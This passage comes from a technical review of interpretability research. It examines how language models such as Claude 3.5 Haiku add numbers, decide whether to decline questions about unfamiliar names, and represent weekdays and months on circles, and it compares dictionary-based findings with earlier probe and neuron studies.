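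The interventions mostly fit the graph. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6 of 36, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, whose last digit matches that of 9 plus 9. But suppressing the latents for the final 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would have given, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the latents for the rough size of each number weakened the size path and left the last-digit path alone. The evidence that the two paths are separate is stronger than the evidence for any precise rule about how they determine a digit.

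### The same latent in other texts

Lindsey and colleagues found that many of the ordinary texts that activated the latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" contained no written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements, in which the model had to predict the minute an observation ended. The observation had started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the likely answer was 45. Another was a table of monthly costs that rose by just under $9,000 at a time, from about $26,900 to about $35,800.

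The strangest case was a citation that ended "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. In the graph for this citation, five latents from the simple sums combined with latents for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. The researchers then replaced the "6 plus 9" latent with one for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A change to exactly 1998 would be hard to explain if the model had simply memorised the date. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model detects that a citation calls for addition and how it selects the numbers to add.

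Lindsey and colleagues also describe a case in which the sum is only a step towards the answer. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model continues with 27. The latents for "4 + 5" promote the output "9", but when other latents indicate that a multiplication follows, the "4 + 5" latents also feed into latents that use the 9 to reach 27. Lindsey and colleagues call the graph for this case suggestive and describe no intervention on it, so it is weaker evidence than the citation example.

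### What prompting would have shown

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same kinds of latents as the graph for the short prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its method.

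A researcher who relied on this answer would have reported that the model adds by the method taught in school, carrying digits, and could have found support for this in the literature. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a layer-by-layer study of Llama 3 8B, cites two papers from 2024 that found signs of carrying in other models with about 7 billion parameters.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) prompted commercial models with sums and examined their mistakes. Every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was out by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from Google's PaLM 2. This suggests that the models worked out the last digit separately from the rest. But these errors alone don't rule out the school method, because forgetting to carry the one also gives an answer that is out by exactly 10.

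### Earlier accounts of addition

The idea that networks represent numbers as points on a circle came from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, for example. In 2022 Liu and colleagues found that such networks generalise to new sums once they arrange the numbers in a circle, and in 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out the method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains it as rotation. On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi a/T$, and the network adds the angles using identities such as

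$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

The model adds the two numbers on several circles with different periods at once. Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that some small networks use a different method.

In June 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported something similar for ordinary addition. They retrained GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on sums until it got 99.7% right. They then translated the output of each attention layer and each MLP into scores for the possible answers, and used Fourier analysis to break those scores into waves. Long waves raised the scores of all numbers close to the answer. Short waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, raised the scores of numbers that had the same remainder as the answer when divided by the period.

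When the researchers removed the long waves from the MLP outputs, accuracy fell to 35.9%, and the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Removing the short waves from the attention outputs reduced accuracy to 78.4% and caused errors smaller than 6. Ameisen and colleagues described the same division between size and last digit nine months later. But in GPT-2 XL, attention did much of the last-digit computation, while in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku that computation appears in latents that stand in for the MLPs.

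In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (October 2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied individual neurons in four open models, patching one at a time to see which affected the answer. In the later half of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the arithmetic. They plotted these neurons' activations against the two numbers, a format that Ameisen and colleagues later adopted. Of these neurons, 91% followed simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180".

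Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer's score rises the most overall. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test it, they removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Ameisen and colleagues write that their findings "broadly agree" with this account.

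In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that three open models represent numbers on a helix. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a weighted combination of

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first term of the fitted helix tracks the number's size, and the other terms place the number on four circles. To test the fit, researchers ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the activation for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. Patching in the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions and 3.09 for a polynomial.

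In their account, attention heads bring the two helices together at the last token, middle-layer MLPs build the helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. They could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices. Ameisen and colleagues call this work complementary to their own, but point out that some important latents, such as those for sums that start with 9, don't fit a description as waves.

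### What the dictionary added

| Claim | Earlier evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The model estimates the size and finds the last digit in parallel | Zhou and colleagues, June 2024; Nikankin and colleagues, October 2024 | Confirmation |
| Some of its number codes repeat, for example every 10 | Small networks, 2022 and 2023; Zhou and colleagues | Confirmation |
| Lookup latents connect the two numbers to properties of their sum | Neurons that respond to particular combinations of numbers | New in detail |
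| The same latent can feed a further calculation | Two-step recall of facts | New in detail |
| The same latent adds in texts that contain no written sum | A circuit shared by digits and number words, 2024 | New in outline |

The first two claims did not need a dictionary, because researchers using other methods had already published them. Their earlier work is stronger evidence of this than any later re-derivation. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds the same types of addition features in the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, but it works from categories that Ameisen and colleagues had already published.

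"New in outline" seems the fairer grade for the last claim, though this is debatable. Nobody seems to have suggested that a model might date a journal article by adding. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Lan and colleagues that one circuit represents both digits and Spanish number words, so one could argue that people expected reuse and that only its scope was new. But digits and number words are two ways of writing the same thing.

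Lindsey and colleagues found the reuse because labelling a latent routinely involves reading the texts that activate it. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons with similar roles in 2024, but plotted their activations only on arithmetic prompts. They could have looked for reuse without a dictionary by running the same neurons on ordinary text, though the pattern might have been harder to spot because most neurons also respond to unrelated things.

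### Later tests with neurons

Two studies from 2026 tested reuse in Llama 3 models without a dictionary. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) wrote the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and found the greatest overlap among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. They then took problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But the successful run had already computed the answer, so the copied activations may have just transferred it. The result is good evidence that the formats share a code for the answer, but weaker evidence that they share the steps leading to it.

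Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that help the model both to add plain numbers and to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron whose activation looks like a simple rule when plotted against the two numbers can therefore also be part of a circular code. At least in this model, the heuristic and Fourier accounts seem to describe the same mechanism.

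Lookup latents may be consistent with the same account. A number's last digit is its position on the circle with period 10, so a latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" responds to one pair of positions on that circle. Such a latent could be part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Researchers could test this by training a transcoder on Llama 3.1 8B and comparing its lookup latents with the 28 neurons.

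Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku may differ in how they work out the size of a sum. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds, including one neuron for results that end in 6. Handling each digit separately is closer to the school method than Claude 3.5 Haiku's approximate size path is.

Both 2026 studies used prompts containing an explicit calculation, sometimes written in words. Neither tested a case like the *Polymer* citation, where the model has to infer that addition is needed. The evidence for such cases still comes from Lindsey and colleagues' examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose activations outside researchers cannot examine.

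## Why a model declines to answer about unknown names

Before Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to names it does not recognise, another team used SAEs to find latents that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. This case therefore shows what an attribution graph can add to an earlier dictionary study and to research that used other tools.

### The circuit for two Michaels

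Lindsey and colleagues invented a name and gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without any surrounding dialogue. The model continued with "Pickleball" and described the game. When they asked in a dialogue which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. Making up an answer, called hallucination, is natural for a model that has learned to continue text. Developers then train the model to avoid this when it acts as an assistant, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for a circuit that prevents hallucination.

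The graph for the start of the apology has two competing paths. Latents related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" latents pushes it more strongly towards the apology. The "can't answer" latents receive input from latents that are active in almost any kind of dialogue and from "unknown name" latents, which respond to the tokens of the name and to a general latent for first names. Neither input depends on a sign that the model lacks the answer, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that declining is the default.

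When the question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball", and the "can't answer" latents are weak or inactive. In this graph, latents related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" latents, which inhibit the "can't answer" group.

This also suggests how a false citation can arise. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Several "known answer" latents were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. Familiarity with Karpathy's name apparently weakened the refusal even though the model lacked the answer.

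| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Strengthen the "known" latents | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan | Suppress the "known answer" latents | Sometimes answers "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Strengthen the "unknown name" latents | Does not decline |
| Batson | Strengthen the "known answer" latents | Makes up an answer |
| Karpathy | Suppress the "known" latents | Eventually declines |

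Most of these results fit the circuit, except that strengthening the "unknown name" latents did not push the model towards declining to answer about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strengths that were high compared with the latents' normal activity, and they infer that they found only part of the mechanism. They report a success rate for the poems, but not for a larger sample of names.

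The interventions are also weaker evidence that the model declines by default than that familiarity affects whether it answers. Suppression usually pushes a latent below zero, so the refusal about Karpathy does not show that the model would decline if the "known" latents were merely inactive.

### What researchers already knew

Almost three years earlier, researchers at Anthropic had studied whether models can tell what they know. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the probability that they knew the answer to a question, without first proposing an answer. The models did this well, although their probabilities were less reliable on new kinds of task.

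In June 2024, Gottesman and Geva trained probes on the activations for an entity's name to estimate how accurately the model would answer questions about that entity (*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*). The probes' scores also reflected how much the model hedged. Both studies found a signal of knowledge without using a dictionary.

The closest precedent is *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues published four months before the Claude study. They had Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

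For each latent in a set of ready-made SAEs, they then calculated the share of known entities that activated it, minus the share of unknown ones:

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

The researchers reversed the sign of the score to find unknown-entity latents. To find general latents, they ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types of entity, so one that recognised only famous players would rank low. In the smaller model, the best known-entity latent responded to "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-entity latent responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". They found similar latents in Llama 3.1 8B.

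Altering these latents also changed how often the model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made the model decline almost every time, and removing that latent's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

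The SAEs were trained on the base model, before any training for dialogue, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that dialogue training made use of a signal that already existed. They also found that strengthening the unknown-entity latent reduced later heads' attention to the name, which could keep the model from retrieving facts about the entity.

By March 2025, the claim that a model represents whether it recognises a name, and that this affects whether it answers, confirmed earlier work. Lindsey and colleagues say that they corroborate Ferrando and colleagues' findings. The graph also showed that dialogue switches on a general group of "can't answer" latents and that recognition switches them off. Ferrando and colleagues' stated findings do not include this arrangement, so "new in detail" is the fairest grade.

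The finding is arguably "new in outline" if its main claim is that declining is the default. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), in its review of earlier work, credits the default-refusal circuit to Lindsey and colleagues. But *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) attributes the default to both studies, so later researchers disagree about where the idea came from.

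### What a probe would have missed

Ferrando and colleagues sorted their entities into two groups before they looked at any latents, so they already knew which distinction they were looking for. They could have found the signal by training a probe on the same two groups, and Gottesman and Geva had already found something close to it with probes. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, later trained probes on the question alone to predict whether the answer would be right. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know", those replies correlated strongly with the probe's score.

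None of this establishes which behaviour is the default. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model declines whenever a score $r$ is positive. Let $k$ be 1 if the model recognises the name, let $u$ be 1 if it registers the name as unknown, and let each be 0 otherwise. There are two possible rules:

$$r = -1 + 2u \quad \text{(answers by default)} \qquad\qquad r = 1 - 2k \quad \text{(declines by default)}$$

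Both rules give −1 for Jordan and +1 for Batkin. They differ only when neither signal is present, when the first model answers and the second declines. A dataset of known and unknown names contains no such case. A linear probe also puts the two groups at opposite ends of one line, and no point on that line obviously represents the absence of both signals.

The graph revealed the second rule because it shows which latents excite or inhibit a given latent, and a latent can be switched off. But a transcoder might represent a single line from either end, so the default still needs to be tested separately.

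Researchers could have used probes to test whether the model declines by default, if they had suspected it. They could train a second probe to separate refusals from answers, and run it on harmless requests that mention no names. If the model declines by default, the probe's reading should be high in the early layers and fall as the model recognises something it can answer. Prompting alone gives only a hint, because the pickleball reply and the apology show that dialogue makes the model more likely to decline, but not that recognising a name reverses this.

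### Steering with and without a dictionary

Later work reproduced the steering without a dictionary. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B in Polish about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka then subtracted the average activation for unfamiliar names from the average for well-known ones to get a direction for familiarity.

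Without steering, the model declined for 24% of the well-known athletes and 73% of the others. When its activations were pushed towards "unfamiliar", it declined for all the well-known athletes. When they were pushed towards "familiar", it declined for none of the others and invented fluent biographies. Random directions of the same size never caused a refusal and often ruined the text. Brzezinka knew of Ferrando and colleagues' result, so the experiment shows only that averaging activations could in principle have revealed the effect. The steering results also fit either rule about the default.

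Averaged activations do not always work, though. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated questions about invented entities from those about real ones. The researchers then added the difference between the two groups' average activations to make the model refuse more often, but it refused less often. An SAE latent responded to 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but strengthening it up to 50 times produced no extra refusals. Only directions built from the model's output vocabulary had some of the intended effect. Evidently, a probe or latent can detect an unknown name without being a good way to control the response.

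*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) raises a more serious problem for the dictionary findings. Che and Li retested Ferrando and colleagues' latents in the same chat model and reproduced the strong steering, which raised refusals from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. On 400 new questions, they then set the unknown-entity latent to a high value within its natural range at the last token of the name. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which chance could explain. Raising the latent at that token to the level that steering reaches increased refusals by 12 points.

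In another test, they copied the latent's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one. This reproduced 12% of the normal difference in refusals between the two questions, which was also too small to distinguish from chance. Copying the value along a direction made from averaged activations reproduced 27%. When they instead copied from the known question into the unknown one to reduce refusals, the latent removed 7% of the difference and the averaged direction removed 61%. In this model, the direction found without a dictionary came closer to what the model uses, though neither accounted for the whole effect.

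Che and Li did not test Claude. Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of latents, which may capture more of a mechanism than one latent does. But they also needed unusually high strengths, so their interventions are open to the same doubt. A better test would copy the natural values of the whole "known answer" group from the Jordan prompt into the Batkin prompt.

### Models that answer by default

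Many models encode whether a name is familiar but do not use that information to decline. Brzezinka also tested the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models in the study. Probes separated real names from invented ones in all three, yet none declined in any of 1,600 answers. Gemma-4-12B declined in 52–64% of its answers about real people, depending on their occupation, but in only 3% of its answers about cities. Its refusals seem to depend on the topic as well as on familiarity.

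Prompting alone can reveal such differences between models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked several models about people of varying prominence. Some models often declined to answer when a name was obscure, while others always gave a confident biography.

Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B does the opposite of Claude and answers by default. On a set of 784 questions, all 147 refusals concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model never declined obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. One SAE latent that promotes the opening "As" (as in "As of my knowledge cutoff") was active in every refusal. A search of all 32,768 latents found no similar latent for made-up answers, so Kazei suggests that the model tries to answer unless something triggers a refusal.

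The missing latent is weak evidence, because the dictionary captured only about half of the variance in these activations. The pattern of refusals is more persuasive. Llama 3.2 3B behaved differently on the same questions, declining 97.5% of the post-cutoff ones it did not answer correctly. Kazei therefore thinks the default depends on how developers train a model after its initial training on text.

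Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied hallucination using ordinary neurons and found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict when it would hallucinate. The same neurons were already predictive in the base models. Interventions linked them to a general tendency to comply too readily with requests, which suggests a cause of made-up answers other than a mistaken sense of familiarity, though the two could operate together. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues tested whether their classifier transferred between datasets, but not whether the same neurons recurred.

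In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the account that differs most from the Claude circuit. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they compared the score of the most likely token to begin an answer with that of the most likely token to begin a refusal. To find the attention heads and MLPs responsible for the difference, they trained a gate on each one and noted which gates stayed open or shut under pressure to do the opposite.

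Components that favoured answering mostly came earlier than those that favoured declining, which were often too weak to change the outcome. Greatly amplifying the answering components almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but amplifying the declining components, even a thousandfold, did not eliminate unwarranted answers. This looks more like answering by default, with a late correction, than declining by default. However, the questions had no definite answer or lacked a necessary passage, and none of the tests focused on unfamiliar names. A model could decline by default when given an unfamiliar name and still lean towards answering a question that only lacks a document.

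## Circles, curves and other features with more than one dimension

A latent has a single direction, so its activation can only show how strongly something is present. That suits a property such as "this name is unfamiliar", but the days of the week form a cycle. A model might represent them as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. No single latent would then represent the whole circle, and a researcher who labelled latents one at a time might find latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" without noticing the circle.

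In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues used SAEs to search GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for features with more than one dimension. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in both models. Later studies have confirmed the weekday circle but changed how researchers interpret it.

### The search for circles

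If a model represents weekdays on a circle, two latents could cover the plane it lies in, but both would have to be active on almost every weekday, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE with enough latents tends to spread many of them around the circle and use only a few for each day. Neighbouring latents then point in similar directions, so grouping latents by direction should bring the circle back together. The search has four steps:

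1. Compute the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of every pair of latents, and group similar ones into clusters.
2. Rebuild the activations using only the latents in one cluster, skipping any activation on which none of them is active.
3. Find the principal components of the rebuilt activations, which are the directions along which they vary most, and plot the points on two components at a time.
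4. Score each plot for whether it shows a genuinely two-dimensional feature or two simpler features combined.

In GPT-2, the researchers sorted about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 clusters and looked at plots of about 500. They saw circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century, usually in the second and third components. The first component mostly tracks how strong the representation is, so the full shape is closer to a cone. In Mistral 7B, they looked at about 2,000 clusters and found circles for days and months again, but no other clear case. The Mistral circles also placed "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

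For the scoring step, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their examples are the latitude and longitude of places, which may be independent, and breeds of dog, which exclude each other. Real activations rarely meet such definitions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature $\mathbf{f}$ comes to each. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

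$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b})$$

Mutual information is zero when one part reveals nothing about the other, so a high index means that no rotation makes the parts independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line:

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\; P\big(|z| < \epsilon\, z_{\text{rms}}\big), \qquad z = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c$$

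Here $\mathbf{v}$ sets the angle of the line and $c$ sets its position, so $z$ grows with a point's distance from the line, and $z_{\text{rms}}$ is the root mean square of $z$ over all points. The researchers used $\epsilon = 0.1$. If a cluster combines two one-dimensional features that are never active together, every point lies on one of two lines, so the index is at least 50%. For points spread evenly around a circle, the index is about 22%.

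The researchers ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$, averaging each index over several pairs of components. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, though another way of combining the two indices put the months 105th. The researchers had already picked out these three clusters by eye, so the ranking shows that the scores roughly agree with human judgment, but not that an automatic search would have found the circles. Someone still has to recognise a circle among the other high-scoring clusters.

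### Do models use the circle?

To test whether the circles affect behaviour, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven days and seven intervals make 49 weekday problems, and twelve months and twelve intervals make 144 month problems. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the weekday problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to do calendar arithmetic.

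The researchers then trained a circular probe, which maps the first five principal components of an activation to a day's position on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's position and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this had almost as much effect on the answer as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

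The researchers fitted that probe without a dictionary. For comparison, they fitted another in the plane they had found by clustering SAE latents from layer 8 of Mistral 7B. The table gives the score of the original answer minus that of the answer for the new day, so a more negative number means a stronger effect.

| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary circular probe | −2.58 | 0.029 |
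| Probe in the SAE plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The ordinary probe did somewhat better at layer 8 but failed at layer 6, where the SAE plane still worked. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a more robust version of the feature. This is interesting, but it comes from one task and one dictionary. The dictionary also wasn't needed for the intervention, because an ordinary probe fitted separately at each layer did slightly better than the SAE plane.

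### How surprising the circle was

By 2024, several findings had suggested that language models might contain circular features. Researchers knew that small networks trained on modular addition arrange numbers in a circle, and Engels and colleagues chose their calendar problems with that work in mind. In 2023 Adam Yedidia found that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark a token's position form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. Those vectors encode a place in the text rather than a concept, but they showed that a language model could learn such a shape. The Anthropic researchers who trained a dictionary on a one-layer model in 2023 had also speculated about feature manifolds, features that form curves or surfaces.

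The finding that language models have features with more than one dimension therefore confirms an earlier idea. Engels and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to find a circle for a concept that affects a language model's behaviour, and they cite nobody who had predicted one for weekdays. The weekday circle is best graded "new in detail", though the detail was not hard to guess. The calendar is an everyday example of modular arithmetic, so anyone looking in a language model for the circles found in toy models might well have started there.

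The researchers also had circles in mind when they searched. They first tried the method on artificial circles, then inspected the plots for known shapes. The search was therefore less open-ended than it sounds, because they could more easily have overlooked an unfamiliar shape. They say they do not know why they found so few interpretable features of this kind. Few may exist, most may have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may have missed them.

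### Finding the circle without a dictionary

The weekday circle is visible without a dictionary. Engels and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the activations on the weekday and month tokens in their own prompts, and the circles appeared at many layers. A researcher who suspected a circle could have found it this way with a few dozen prompts.

The method works so well because those prompts differ in little besides the date and the interval. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, used more varied sentences, in which three people did something on different dates. Principal components and two other standard methods did not recover the circle of dates from these. Their own method requires the researcher to propose a shape by stating how far apart any two values should be.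 If $\delta$ is the gap between two dates as a fraction of a year, the distance for a circle is

$$d = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big)$$

so 31 December is close to 1 January. The method then looks for a projection $W$ of the activations that reproduces these distances, by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j)\|^2 - d_{ij}^2\right)^2$$

Fitting several shapes and comparing their errors on new data shows which fits best. Circles fitted dates best, while lengths of time mostly fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. The shape also depended on the task. When the prompt went on to ask who was born in a certain season, the activations at the end of the prompt formed separate clusters instead of a circle.

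To test whether the shapes matter, Tiblias and colleagues added noise to them in Llama 3.2 3B. Adding noise to as few as two dimensions of the fitted space made the model less accurate, but the same noise in random spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. They acknowledge that several shapes often score almost equally well, and that the method can only test shapes somebody has proposed.

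The probe in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) finds a feature's shape without the researcher having to guess it. The researcher supplies activations labelled with values, such as years. The probe learns which functions of the year it can best predict from the activations, and these functions determine the curve. For example, if a linear probe can separate the 1970s from both earlier and later decades, the years cannot all lie on one straight line. In Llama 2 7B, the probe found a curve for the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books, and a curved surface for the locations of about 17,400 places in the United States. Moving activations along the time curve had some success in making the model give a chosen release year.

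Modell did not test weekdays, and the method may need tens of thousands of labelled examples for large models. Like the method of Tiblias and colleagues, it also requires someone to choose the concept. Both methods came after the SAE result, which Tiblias and colleagues set out to confirm, so they are evidence only of what other tools can find in principle. But weekdays are such an obvious concept to test that someone would probably have found the circle soon without a dictionary.

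### Seven points or a continuous ring

The 2024 study also suggested that the weekday circle might represent time continuously. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this idea directly in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026) and concluded that the circle consists of seven separate states. They studied three open models, and their main results come from Llama 3.1 8B.

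They averaged the activations for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved activations around this curve in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. Steps near a day had little effect, while steps between days had a large effect. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier research had found low sensitivity around activations that occur naturally, so this suggests the model does not normally use the gaps between days.

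The researchers also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

- **Time of day:** different clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.
- **Uncertainty:** sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved activations along a day's spoke towards the centre, and not around the circle towards the other day.
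- **Ordinary text:** in nearly 33,000 excerpts from the web, the positions of each day looked widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shared shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

An intervention confirmed that the small shifts do not encode the time. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the researchers moved the activation on "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. The model does represent the time of day, but in a direction outside the circle. A change of the same size in that direction, which was taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

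Gupta and colleagues note that changes in the scores for weekday names explain only part of the sensitivity pattern. They also note that weekdays have only seven values, so a concept such as colour may behave differently.

The 2024 indices could not have settled the question. If all seven days are equally common and sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, a straight line can pass through at most two of them, which gives a mixture index of about 29%. That is not much more than the 22% for an even ring, so both arrangements count as irreducible.

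### Calendar arithmetic without rotation

Engels and colleagues described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in the calendar problems, which suggests that the model adds two days to Monday by moving two places around the circle, much as the toy models do. Feucht and colleagues, who identified the 28 shared addition neurons discussed earlier, found a different method in Llama 3.1 8B. To work out six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February.

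One piece of evidence is how late the circle appears. The model combines the month and the interval on the last token at layer 18, but a circular probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer on that token until layers 22 to 25. This fits a 2024 observation that the answer also lay on a circle at layer 25 in Mistral 7B, although the circle became visible only after Engels and colleagues had subtracted everything that the starting day and the interval explained separately.

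Patching gives stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues took the part of a month problem's activation that holds the answer and copied it into an ordinary sum. The model then produced the total before conversion to a month, such as 14 for six months after August, or sometimes 114. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a month problem, made the model answer "February". For month problems the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying into a sum produced the right total in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

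| Claim about the circle | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Models arrange dates in calendar order on a circle | Tiblias and colleagues found it in several model families without a dictionary |
| Positions between weekdays represent the time of day | Gupta and colleagues found no such effect |
| Models add days or months by moving around the circle | Feucht and colleagues found ordinary addition in Llama 3.1 8B |

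These findings are consistent with the 2024 interventions, which changed the starting day, because a model can read the day from a circle and still do the addition in another form. Feucht and colleagues did not study Mistral 7B, so that model may use a different method.

### Unsupervised searches for other curves

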